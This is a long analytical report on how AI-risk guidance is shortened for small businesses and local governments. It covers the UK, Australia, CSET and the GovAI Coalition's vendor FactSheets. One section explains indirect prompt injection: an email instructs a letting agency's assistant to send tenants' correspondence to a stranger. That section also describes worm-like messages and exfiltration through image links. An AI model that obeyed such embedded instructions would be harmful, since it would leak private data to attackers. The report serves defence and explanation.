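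Insurance claims are a better measure because they record actual losses. Certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to 2022 data cited in the evaluation. The more recent figure is 92%, which the UK government presents as "proving it works".

Careful firms are more likely to apply for a certificate, so the figure does not prove that certificates prevented claims. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year. Certified firms would then claim less often even if the certificate had no effect, because a larger share of them are careful.

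| | 100 certified firms | 100 uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 90 | 20 |
| Careless firms | 10 | 80 |
| Expected claims | 1.9 | 8.2 |

Certified firms make 77% fewer claims, but the certificate may not be the reason. DSIT's evaluation warns that scheme users "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure", and most users thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme.

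But selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. With the claim rates in this example, even a perfect sorting of careful from careless firms would produce a gap of only 90%. The controls could also plausibly prevent attacks. In a 2015 assessment cited in the evaluation, Such and colleagues found that the five controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. The scheme probably prevents some attacks, but nobody can calculate how many from the claims data.

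Few eligible organisations take part. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million held a certificate by February 2024, fewer than 1%. According to the UK government, certification bodies issued 38,591 basic-level certificates in the year to June 2025, still below 1%. In the evaluation, the most common main reason for first getting a certificate was that government contracts required it, which 35% of users gave. AIME had no certificate, and with the procurement plan gone, using it would not have helped firms qualify for government contracts either.

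A certificate for responsible AI could supply that incentive, but it would be harder to design. An assessor can check whether a laptop has the latest updates, but has no comparable test for the question "Do you have clear definitions of fairness?" A firm that needs the certificate to win a contract has an obvious reason to write a definition and then ignore it. This would probably lead to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan describe, unless the assessor also examined what the AI system did.

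### Australia's ten guardrails become six practices

The Australian government published a *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* in 2024 with ten "guardrails", its term for things an organisation should do. A year later it condensed them into six practices in its *Guidance for AI adoption*, which comes in two versions. The "foundations" version is for organisations that are new to AI governance or use AI in low-risk ways. The "implementation" version is for those with mature governance, technical capabilities or high-risk uses.

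The foundations version divides the actions under each practice into "getting started" (13 in total) and "next steps" (17 in total). The table shows where the subject of each guardrail now appears.

| Subject of the 2024 guardrail | Place in the foundations version |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Practice 1, "Decide who is accountable" |
| Risk management | Practice 3, "Measure and manage risks" |
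| Data governance and security | One starting action under practice 5 |
| Testing and monitoring | Practice 5, "Test and monitor" |
| Human oversight | Practice 6, "Maintain human control" |
| Telling people about AI | Practice 4, "Share essential information" |
| Letting people challenge decisions | One starting action under practice 2, "Understand impacts and plan accordingly" |
| Openness between suppliers and customers | Next steps under practices 1 and 4 |
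| Keeping records | An AI register under practice 4, and general advice to keep records |
| Consulting the people affected | A next step under practice 2, after a first assessment of who they are |

The guide covers all ten subjects, so the shortening mostly changed their order and prominence. Suppliers lost the most prominence. A small firm that stops after the starting actions will ask its vendor for proof of testing, but it will not have settled who is responsible for which part of the system. Respondents in Britain had trouble with their supplier relationships.

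The guide comes with templates for an AI policy, a register of AI systems and a risk screening. The screening template, the Australian Government's *AI screening questions*, is a short questionnaire for firms to complete before they spend money on a system. It has no scores, and a "yes" to any question means that the system may need stricter controls. The government rates a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings as generally lower risk than a system that handles complaints and refunds automatically. The bicycle-parts owner can use that comparison to judge her own chatbot, and she might decide not to let it handle refunds before it has given any wrong answers. However, for more examples of high-risk uses, the page refers readers to Article 6 and Annex III of the EU AI Act, which an Australian shopkeeper is unlikely to read.

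Which of the two versions an organisation should use depends on its expertise and its level of risk, but organisations with high-risk uses don't always have expertise. A recruitment agency with six employees may have a high-risk use, such as a tool that rejects applicants, and no specialists. The guidance directs that agency to the implementation version, which suits organisations with more experience. This case is difficult for any short guide, because the agency needs more help than the bicycle-parts firm but is less able to use a longer document.

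### An advice service for small Australian firms

A person who can answer questions might help such an agency more than either version. Australia has funded a similar service, SAAM ("SafeAI Made Easy"), as one of four government-backed centres for AI adoption. *Helping small and medium enterprises adopt AI effectively and responsibly*, from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, describes SAAM as free, quick and practical. Small firms can "Ask SAAM" for advice, which draws on the 2024 standard and on international frameworks. The institute's partners include Microsoft, Atlassian and KPMG, which sell software or consulting.

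The institute does not state how many firms have used SAAM or what any of them changed afterwards. Usage figures would indicate whether small firms know the service exists, but not whether they acted on the advice.

There is also little evidence on what Australian firms do. *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* (Vido, 2026) cites a survey by MYOB, an accounting software company, in which 85% of small and medium-sized firms had no formal policy on AI. Vido works for MYOB, and the survey measures only whether firms have a formal policy, so it covers only the first level of uptake.

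### CSET's five steps

Researchers who write long guides have begun to shorten them too. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, had combined the advice in many existing frameworks into one detailed guide. CSET then concluded that this was probably still too much for small organisations, and that they might respond by avoiding AI altogether or by using it without protection. It proposed five first steps:

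1. Assess whether the organisation is ready for AI, and accept that the answer may be no.
2. Write guidelines for employees who use AI tools on their own initiative, and train them.
3. Choose a suitable use by starting from an existing problem and considering solutions without AI.
4. Limit the project, for example by renting a system instead of building one, and by restricting what it can access and do.
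5. Give priority to a few protections: control the data, secure the infrastructure and test the model.

CSET's first and third steps include the option of not using AI. Its researchers cite early evidence that small businesses can benefit from letting others adopt first. The fourth step reduces the need for expertise. For example, an owner can prevent a chatbot from issuing wrong refunds by not letting it issue any, without understanding why language models make mistakes.

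CSET's five steps omit several of the Australian guide's starting actions, such as telling customers that they are dealing with AI, giving people a way to challenge a decision and keeping a register of systems. These mostly serve people outside the firm. CSET's list gives more attention to the firm's own data, money and security, perhaps because an owner has the strongest motive to protect those. The five steps also omit monitoring and consultation, which the longer guidance emphasises. CSET argues that small organisations have an advantage in both, because their managers know their staff and customers and can notice problems quickly. That is plausible for the bicycle-parts firm, where the owner may hear every complaint, but less so for the recruitment agency, since rejected applicants seldom learn that software rejected them.

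### What happened to the advice on testing

Each guide also had to shorten the finding that a system can perform much worse in use than on familiar examples. The last column of the table shows the least the bicycle-parts firm could do and still reasonably claim to have followed the advice.

| Guide | Advice | Least the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| AIME draft | Monitor whether all systems are "performing as expected" | The owner ticks "yes" because nobody has complained |
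| Australia, getting started | Ask the supplier for proof of testing, decide how to test the system and do so before using it, then monitor it | An employee types in ten polite questions about products he knows |
| Australia, next steps | Try to break the system before others do, and consider an independent tester | He also tries to trick the chatbot into promising a refund |
| CSET | Check the provider's claims, and test under "realistic and stressed conditions" | He uses real customer emails, and adds some unusually difficult ones |

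CSET preserved the finding in four words. The Australian starting action is longer but omits the finding, so length was not the reason for the omission. It leaves readers to decide how to test, with no hint that easy questions are a poor choice. A sentence such as "use real questions from customers, including badly written ones" would fit in either guide.

Like NIST's framework, these guides don't specify how many test questions to use or what error rate is acceptable. A guide written for a single use of AI could specify both. DSIT acknowledged that guidance for particular sectors might be valuable, and the BridgeAI briefings are a step towards it.

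### How short a guide can safely be

Besides being quicker to read, a short guide can name specific protections, whereas a management standard requires a firm to have a process for choosing its own. The Cyber Essentials evaluation included 53 organisations that held a certificate for ISO 27001, the larger international standard on information security, but not for Cyber Essentials. Although they had gone through a demanding process, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported.

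A guide can be clear and popular without changing what anyone does. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) carefully reduced the Act to 12 items. They rated its articles for relevance to software teams and matched the most relevant ones to problems that such teams had already reported. Practitioners found the items understandable and relevant, but how feasible they seemed depended on the maturity of the organisation. The researchers asked 11 people, most of them from organisations with at least 500 employees, for their opinions of the items, but did not measure whether any team carried them out. Small firms without developers would probably find the list harder to follow.

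The strongest reason to trust Cyber Essentials is that its designers had some basis for choosing its five controls over others. Many common attacks exploit the same few weaknesses, and Such and colleagues could count how many vulnerabilities the controls dealt with. The AI guides have no equivalent basis. DSIT looked for themes that its source frameworks shared, which is a reasonable way to find what experts agree on, but advice can appear in every framework and still prevent little harm in a shop. None of AIME's ten sections, Australia's six practices or CSET's five steps is based on a count of what goes wrong when small firms use AI. With such a count, writers could cut advice about rare problems from a two-page guide and use the space to explain properly how to test a chatbot.

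## How warnings about prompt injection travelled from research papers to small businesses

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. Someone places text in the model's input, and the model follows it as though the software's operator had written it. In February 2023, security researchers described the form that matters most to an ordinary office. In January 2026, a guide for small businesses in Australia and New Zealand included a short passage on prompt injection. Specialists had published a good deal of advice in between, but much of it is missing from the guide.

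### How the attack works

A letting agency might have an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send replies. The assistant's software adds each message to instructions such as "answer routine questions about viewings and repairs", then passes the combined text to a language model. The model divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what follows, one token at a time. It processes the instructions and the message in the same way, with no separate channel for commands.

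A stranger could write to ask about a flat and add a passage telling the assistant to send him the agency's recent correspondence with its tenants. The model may treat this passage as another instruction. If so, it produces a request to search the mailbox and another to send the results, and the software carries out both. The stranger doesn't need to know anything about machine learning, and he doesn't need a password because the assistant already has access to the mailbox.

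Websites have long had a flaw that looks similar to prompt injection, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a careless developer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. A reliable remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

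David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models may never have a remedy equivalent to the one for SQL injection. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, label outside text as data, or scan that text for attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but none of them separates instructions from data as strictly as a database can.

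### The first warnings, for researchers and developers

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could also put instructions in a web page, document or email for another person's assistant to read. They called this indirect prompt injection and made it work on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own applications built with the model GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and it followed instructions there that the user could not see.

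The paper anticipated the letting agency's problem, since it described attacks on assistants that read email, have access to personal data and send messages. It also described a message that makes an assistant send copies of it to other people, as a computer worm does. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. The researchers had little advice for users because they thought effective protections were lacking.

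The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, turned the finding into instructions. It publishes ranked lists of security risks, mainly for people who build software, and its 2023 list for language-model applications put prompt injection first. OWASP's *LLM01*, the entry on the subject, explains that models do not separate instructions from outside data, so no protection inside the model is foolproof. It therefore advises developers to give the model only the access it needs, have the software ask the user before it sends or deletes email, and mark untrusted content as such.

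A developer who knows the reason for this advice can apply it to cases the entry does not mention. If the model might act on anything it reads, an assistant that processes invoices needs the same limits as one that processes email.

### A comparison that misled specialists

Many security professionals with experience of websites assumed that prompt injection worked like SQL injection, according to David C. Other publications encouraged the comparison. Sarsekar and Mirzan, in *Prompt Injection*, a page on OWASP's website, liken the attack to command injection, which belongs to the same family as SQL injection. The security company ThreatDown attributes a version of the comparison to the NCSC in its headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*.

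Related knowledge usually helps people absorb a new finding, as Cohen and Levinthal argued, but knowing about SQL injection led people to the wrong remedy for prompt injection, which was to clean the input. An attacker can reword a request in endless ways, so a filter that blocks known phrases will miss many others.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the computer security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. Since it may be impossible to prevent the model from being tricked, designers should limit its powers with ordinary software that it cannot override. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger cannot search the letting agency's mailbox, so the assistant should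 not be able to search it while handling a stranger's email. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model at all.

### What reached small businesses

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide, *Artificial intelligence for small business*, appeared on 14 January 2026, about five weeks after David C's article. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) lists the guide's three partners in *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026): the Directorate, which is a government security agency, NCSC-NZ itself, and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia. The guide covers data leaks, unreliable or manipulated outputs, and weaknesses at suppliers. Prompt injection comes under the second of these headings, along with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

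The table compares the guide with the specialist texts. The last two rows are later than the guide.

| Text | Intended reader | Main advice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Researchers and developers | Develop defences | Text that a model retrieves can act as instructions |
| OWASP, 2023 | Developers | Limit access, and ask the user before sending or deleting email | Models do not separate instructions from data |
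| David C, December 2025 | Security professionals | Reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text | The same, and a full remedy may never exist |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, January 2026 | Small business owners | Check outputs, involve a person in high-stakes decisions, choose trusted vendors | Attackers can trick AI with disguised requests |
| Six national agencies, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Use AI agents only for low-risk tasks, never with broad access | Agents inherit the weaknesses of language models |
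| OWASP, August 2026 | Developers and security teams | Assume the attack will succeed, and limit what the model can reach | The model's boundary will eventually fail |

The small-business guide leaves out the reason. Its glossary defines prompt injection as malicious instructions in "user inputs", which describes a hacker typing to a chatbot. This roughly fits the guide's own example, a chatbot that answers customers. But at the letting agency, the user is an employee who has no wish to attack anything, and the dangerous text arrives in an email from outside. An owner who had read the definition carefully would have no reason to suspect the email.

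The narrower wording also appears in texts for specialists. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* opens with a definition that refers to "user prompts". But the small-business guide does not cite OWASP's list, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Without the reason behind it, the advice is hard to apply to the agency's assistant. An employee who checks its outputs may find nothing wrong with a reply to a tenant, even though the assistant has also sent the tenants' correspondence to a stranger. The guide recommends human involvement "especially in high-stakes or sensitive operations", but a reply about a broken boiler does not look high-stakes. OWASP had listed sending email among the actions that need approval. The guide also recommends access controls, but its example is a rule that only managers may read financial reports, which limits what employees can see without changing the assistant's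 permissions.

The guide ends with a checklist of nine statements for the owner to tick, such as "I know who owns the data: my business or the AI vendor". None covers what the AI tool can do, so the owner of the letting agency could truthfully tick all nine while the assistant had full access to the mailbox and permission to write to anyone.

The missing content would have fit in a 20-word sentence that includes both the reason and a specific action: "An assistant may follow instructions hidden in the emails it reads, so do not let it send anything without approval."

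### Whether the guide chose the right risks

A short guide has to leave things out, and incident records give some support for concentrating on risks other than prompt injection. For its 2026 list, OWASP combined a vote by practitioners with records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking. Prompt injection came first again, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, which includes hallucinations, was among the leading threats by number of incidents. The guide illustrates its three risks with cases that were not prompt injection attacks: a contractor who uploaded health records to an AI system, a lawyer who submitted invented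 cases to a court, and an education business that had not installed a security update.

OWASP attributes the low count to the work of security teams, who prevent many of these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible for a bank, but the count alone doesn't show whether attacks were blocked or never attempted. The records also come from public vulnerability databases, where a letting agency's misdirected emails would seldom appear. If OWASP is right about security teams, a firm without one is at greater risk than the count suggests. The practitioners' vote is weakened by the project's sponsorship, which comes from companies in the AI security market such as F5 and WitnessAI (OWASP, 2026).

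"Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires, ranks third, up from sixth. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident records match most clearly. The remedy is to limit the model's permissions, which also reduces the damage from prompt injection, so there would have been good reason to include that limit even in a guide based purely on incidents.

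### Retellings and later guidance

The message changed again when the press reported on the guide. Cyber Daily's *ASD releases guide for small businesses combating AI scams* (2026) appeared the day the guide came out, and Sybiz ran a similar headline, *New guide helps businesses guard against AI powered scams*. Both headlines are about criminals who use AI, whereas the guide is about the risks of a firm's own AI tools. An owner who saw only a headline might warn staff about convincing fake emails without considering that the firm's AI assistant reads those emails too.

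Guidance that fits the letting agency came out less than four months later, but it was written for other readers. On 1 May 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint advice from six agencies in five countries on AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and NCSC-NZ, two of the three partners behind the small-business guide, helped write it. The agencies warn that a phishing email can carry instructions for an agent that monitors a mailbox. They give an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permission.

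The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out connecting an agent to the letting agency's main mailbox, which holds tenants' bank details. The small-business guide contains no such warning. In July the Australian Signals Directorate published another sheet for small firms, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), but it covers hackers who use AI to find weaknesses, especially in websites.

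Meanwhile, OWASP's document for specialists grew from 46 pages in the 2025 edition to 122 in the 2026 edition, according to Citadelo. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, which suggests that the people who build these products do look at it.

### What the letting agency can control

The agency cannot change how the model processes text, but it can often decide what the assistant may do.

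| What the assistant may do | What a successful attack could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read the whole mailbox and write to anyone | The attacker receives tenants' bank details |
| Read the whole mailbox and reply only to the sender | The same, because the attacker is the sender |
| Read the whole mailbox and write drafts that an employee sends | An employee might send a harmful draft without noticing |
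| Read one message and the public property listings, and reply to the sender | The attacker receives a wrong or embarrassing answer |

The arrangement in the second row fails because the danger comes from combining private information, a stranger's text and a way to send things out. An owner could easily settle on it because it looks cautious. The last row follows the rule David C recommends, but it makes the assistant less useful, since it can no longer look up when the plumber is due.

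Requiring an employee's approval is the obvious compromise, but how well it works depends on what the employee sees. OWASP warned in its 2023 entry that a manipulated model may hide or alter information before it reaches the user. If the assistant shows only its own summary, such as "reply to a question about the flat", the employee will approve it. Ordinary software, rather than the model, has to display the actual recipient, the full text and any attachments. Even then, someone who approves eighty harmless drafts a day will probably stop reading them closely.

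The protections therefore fall into two groups. The firm controls:

- whether to connect an assistant to email at all, and to which mailbox
- what the assistant may read, send and delete, as far as the product offers those settings
- whether an employee has to approve messages before they go out
- whether anyone looks through the sent messages afterwards

Only the vendor controls:

- how strongly the model favours its operator's instructions over text in an email
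- how the software labels outside text and scans it for attacks
- which permission settings exist, and what the approval screen displays
- whether the assistant's answers can load images from outside websites

Stopping an AI model from sending email does not close every route by which private text can leak. OWASP's entry on prompt injection describes an attack in which the model's answer includes a link to an image on the attacker's site. The user's browser fetches the image automatically, and the web address it requests contains the private text. A letting agency would have no practical way to discover this for itself.

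### The case for safe defaults

If the assistant's default settings let it write drafts but not send them, the letting agency would have that protection without reading any guide. This would skip most of the steps between the research paper and the member of staff, including those where the reason got lost. It would also reach the many businesses that use AI but know of no guidance on it. Vendors are also better placed to act, because they employ people who understand the attack and can change the product for all their customers at once.

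The history of SQL injection is the best evidence for this approach. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults and methods, and the flaw is now rare in websites. Shopkeepers with websites presumably benefited without learning what SQL was. This is an expert's account of a trend, not a controlled comparison. David C fears that generative AI could go through a similar period of breaches.

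Prompt injection has no counterpart to the parameterised query, so a default setting cannot remove the flaw. It can only make attacks less likely to work or limit the damage when they do. The joint guidance on agents recommends both kinds of measure. Among other things, it advises developers to filter inputs for injected instructions, and it advises vendors and operators to introduce agents in phases with gradually increasing access and set them to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The guidance does not report how much any of its recommended practices reduces successful attacks.

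### Objections to relying on defaults

Customers can change defaults, and often have reason to. An owner who bought an assistant to save time may switch off the approval step in the first week. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. A vendor could make the riskiest settings harder to reach, or have them expire after a month, but this would annoy customers who had chosen them sensibly.

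Vendors also choose defaults partly for their own benefit. According to the small-business guide, some AI providers may use customers' data to train their models, depending on the settings or subscription type. An owner on a cheap plan therefore cannot assume that the default settings are the safest. A vendor competing on convenience has a similar motive to let its assistant send email by default.

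Even a well-meaning vendor does not know the customer's setting. Permission to answer routine enquiries is fairly harmless at the bicycle-parts firm if the assistant sees only product questions, but at the letting agency it exposes bank details and copies of passports. The instruction to stop in uncertain cases can also fail, because a model following an attacker's instruction may show no sign of uncertainty. The joint guidance addresses this elsewhere by recommending that designers or operators (at a small firm, the operator is the owner) decide which actions need approval, and never the agent itself.

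Defaults may also create false confidence. Suppose a vendor's filter blocks 99% of attacks, and an attacker sends 100 differently worded messages. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower if the filter recognises a pattern common to all the messages, or higher if the attacker learns from failures. But an owner who reads "blocks 99% of attacks" is likely to think the protection is nearly complete, and may connect the assistant to the accounts system as well. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

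This objection is much weaker for defaults that restrict permissions, because permissions are easier to check than filters. Testing a filter requires someone who knows how to attack it. An employee who sends a few clumsy test messages will learn little, like the one who typed ten polite questions into the bicycle firm's chatbot. But the owner or her IT provider can confirm in the account settings that the assistant has no permission to send email, and no wording of an incoming message can change that.

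## Shared policy templates among American local governments

A buyer can answer only some of her questions by checking the account settings. For the rest, such as what the vendor does with her data, she has to ask the vendor, which has little reason to spend time on one small customer. Local governments in the United States have tried asking vendors as a group.

In 2023, staff who handled AI and digital privacy for the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products used data, but the companies were reluctant to tell them. According to the GovAI Coalition's account of its founding, the staff found that people in other agencies had the same concerns, and about 50 agencies attended a first meeting in early November 2023. The group became the GovAI Coalition, which writes policies, contract terms and questionnaires that any public agency can copy. It published the first of them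 on 13 March 2024.

### Growth and conversion to a nonprofit

At that launch, the GovAI Coalition (2024) had over 400 members from more than 150 agencies. By August of the following year, the GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 2,500 members and 850 agencies. Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reports more than 3,000 members and 900 agencies for April 2026. Members join by submitting a registration form, so these figures measure interest in the templates rather than use of them.

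On 7 April 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, which officials expected to take about nine months. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation pays for the change. Other foundations were reluctant to fund a government-backed body, according to a council memo reported by San José Spotlight, and the coalition had relied on volunteers. Its board members will now serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for particular cities.

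The nonprofit also plans to raise money from paid events, training and private-sector sponsorship, according to Macasero in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. If the sponsors include AI vendors, the nonprofit will depend partly on money from companies it helps cities question.

### The "0-to-90" sequence

The coalition arranges its main templates under five questions, in a sequence it calls "0-to-90", for agencies that have no AI rules at all.

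| Question | Template | What the agency does with it |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI usefully do for us? | Use case guides | Looks up how other agencies use AI |
| How do we prepare to use and govern it? | AI policy and governance handbook | Sets principles, names responsible people and decides which systems need a review |
| Which vendors can we work with? | AI FactSheet and a public registry of completed ones | Reads a vendor's answers to standard questions |
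| How do we make vendors meet our expectations? | Vendor agreement | Adds clauses to the contract |
| What do we do when AI goes wrong? | Incident response plan | Prepares for a failure in advance |

There is also an impact assessment form, on which staff record how a proposed system could affect people.

The policy and handbook contain blanks for the agency to fill in. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) includes a checklist for recognising AI, and a product counts as AI if the answer to any question is "yes". One question is whether the technology uses data to provide "predictions, recommendations, insights, or decisions". That would cover a spreadsheet that forecasts next year's budget, so an agency that applied it strictly would have to review a lot of ordinary software.

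The handbook deals with this by having staff sort systems before any full review. According to *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), staff consider how severe the harm could be and whether the people affected can opt out. A resident who distrusts a chatbot about rubbish collection can telephone instead, and the worst likely outcome is a missed collection. Someone whose application for housing aid goes through a ranking system cannot opt out and could lose much more. Staff can approve a "minimal risk" system without further review.

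The vendor agreement is a set of clauses that a city attaches to its contract. The clauses require the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, remedy them, and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system's performance.

The GovAI Coalition's short guide *How to start governing & using AI* sets out the first steps for an agency. The agency finds people who handle cybersecurity, legal matters, purchasing and technology, and one person willing to be its AI expert. This person "doesn't need to be an expert today" and can learn through the coalition's videos and committees. The agency then agrees on a policy with its leaders, gives each template to whoever needs it, sets up a regular meeting on AI and shares its own documents with other members. One person may fill several of these roles, so a small town can follow the steps, but the whole arrangement may then depend on one volunteer who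 has another job.

The policy template includes a list of prohibited uses. In its slides, the coalition advises an agency to choose its "red lines", confirm that no department is already crossing them, and then add them to the list. This avoids conflict with the police department, but it also means the bans don't stop anything the agency already does. They could still matter if a department later wants to buy a tool for a prohibited use.

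### What the FactSheet asks a vendor

Of the templates, the FactSheet has the clearest origin in research. A footnote on Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* credits IBM Research, whose scientists had proposed that AI suppliers describe their products in a standard document. The coalition adapted the idea for public purchasing.

The table lists the fields of the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The example in the right-hand column is a town clerk with no technical training who wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about permits and rubbish collection.

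| Field | What the vendor has to state | What the clerk can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overview, purpose, intended domain | What the system does and where, with its options and default settings | Whether this is what the town needs |
| Training data | What data the vendor used, how often it adds more, and whether it had the rights | Whether the data resemble her town's, but not whether the vendor had the rights |
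| Test data | What data and conditions the vendor tested with | Whether any came from a similar town |
| Model information | The general type of model | Very little |
| Update procedure | How often the model changes, and whether users can keep the old version | Whether the town could cope with the changes |
| Inputs and outputs | What goes in and comes out, and which other software it works with | Most of it, with help from IT staff |
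| Performance metrics | The measures, the current results, and how users can monitor them | Whether there are any numbers, but not whether they are good |
| Bias | Which biases the system has, and how it handles them | Only that "none" is implausible |
| Robustness | How it handles unusual cases, and whether it learns from corrections | Very little |
| Optimal and poor conditions | When it works well or badly, and which errors it makes | Whether the town's conditions are among the bad ones |
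| Explanation | How it explains its outputs, and who can understand them | Whether she understands an example |
| Jurisdiction considerations | Which local or industry rules matter | Little without a lawyer |
| Data protection | Security frameworks and certificates | Whether a certificate exists |
| Monitoring | How anyone notices problems, and whether a person can override the system | Whether the override works in a demonstration |
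| Management of bias | How to monitor or adjust it | Very little |
| Studies | Whether anyone has studied its accuracy or bias, and whether the agency may read the results | Who did the study, but not whether it was sound |
| Flagging issues | How the agency can report errors | Whether the route is practical |
| Accessibility | How people with disabilities can use it | A good deal, if she asks some of them to try it |
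| Responsible AI strategy | A link to the vendor's policy | Whether it exists |

The clerk can therefore judge many of the answers about how the product fits her town, but few about how well it works. The most useful exception is the field on conditions in which the product performs poorly, because she can judge it just by knowing her own town. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a vendor of autonomous drones that was open about the technology's limits. The city responded by changing its rules to keep the drones out of environments where they were inaccurate.

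Performance figures are much harder to use, even for specialists. A privacy manager in a city of more than 500,000 people told the same researchers that her department asked vendors for these figures, but wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Templates like the coalition's let each city set its own threshold because cities accept different levels of risk, but the clerk probably has no basis for choosing one.

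### What vendors wrote

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a published rubric. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods".

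Twenty-one of the FactSheets reported no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure. Other FactSheets gave a number, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test.

That figure means little unless the clerk knows what the questions were. Suppose a chatbot answers every simple question correctly and half of the difficult ones. If a fifth of the test questions are difficult, it scores 90% (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%). If half of her residents' questions are difficult, only 75% of the answers they get will be right. The vendor's figure would be true, but the town would get two and a half times as many wrong answers as she expected.

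Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors worried that competitors could read a public FactSheet or obtain it through a public records request. Many had built their product on another company's language model, so they could not describe the model's training data. Several saw the form as advertising, including one who wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the product. This is reasonable, since the coalition publishes the forms in a searchable registry for buyers.

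The coalition mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete, not that its answers are accurate or informative. Kuehnert and colleagues advise against using FactSheets alone to certify quality or evaluate a system technically, and suggest treating them as the start of a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". The clerk could ask who does the review, how many answers they read and what they changed last month. She could ask these questions without training in statistics, but the vendor would have to answer them.

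The researchers attended the coalition's meetings as volunteers and worked with its leaders, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. Their sample probably makes vendors as a whole look better than they are, because it includes only companies that agreed to complete the form.

### Does sharing save work?

Templates could help a city because staff can copy a document instead of writing one, and because a vendor may take a request more seriously if hundreds of other customers make it too.

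It is fairly clear that agencies reuse the documents. Sacramento County is one example, and the FactSheet also appears on the website of ICMA, an association of city and county managers. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Cities had taken questions from the FactSheet for their requests to vendors, and many employees had used wording from the vendor agreement. Most of the cities planned to adopt the parts that mattered most to them rather than whole templates.

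Nobody seems to have measured how many hours shared templates save. They save the least time on the hardest parts of writing a policy. A clerk can copy a definition of AI in a minute, but still has to decide who reviews purchases and what happens when that person objects.

The coalition also shares finished contracts, through a hub it runs with the company Pavilion. "Piggybacking" means buying under a contract that another government has already negotiated. If the original contract has strong AI clauses, the second city gets them with almost no effort. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities often added no terms of their own when they piggybacked, so a weak contract would spread just as easily.

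### Does sharing give cities bargaining power?

A common form makes it easier for vendors to cooperate, because they can fill it in once for many customers. Refusing should also lose a vendor more business, at least if members turn away vendors that refuse. To join the coalition's vendor registry, a company pledges to complete and maintain FactSheets for the systems it intends to sell to governments.

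By August 2025 the registry held more than 50 completed FactSheets, according to the coalition. This is some evidence of influence, but a vendor looking for publicity would have filled in the form without any pressure. The quality of the answers is a better test, and it was poor, because vendors mostly left out the information on data and performance that they had reason to withhold.

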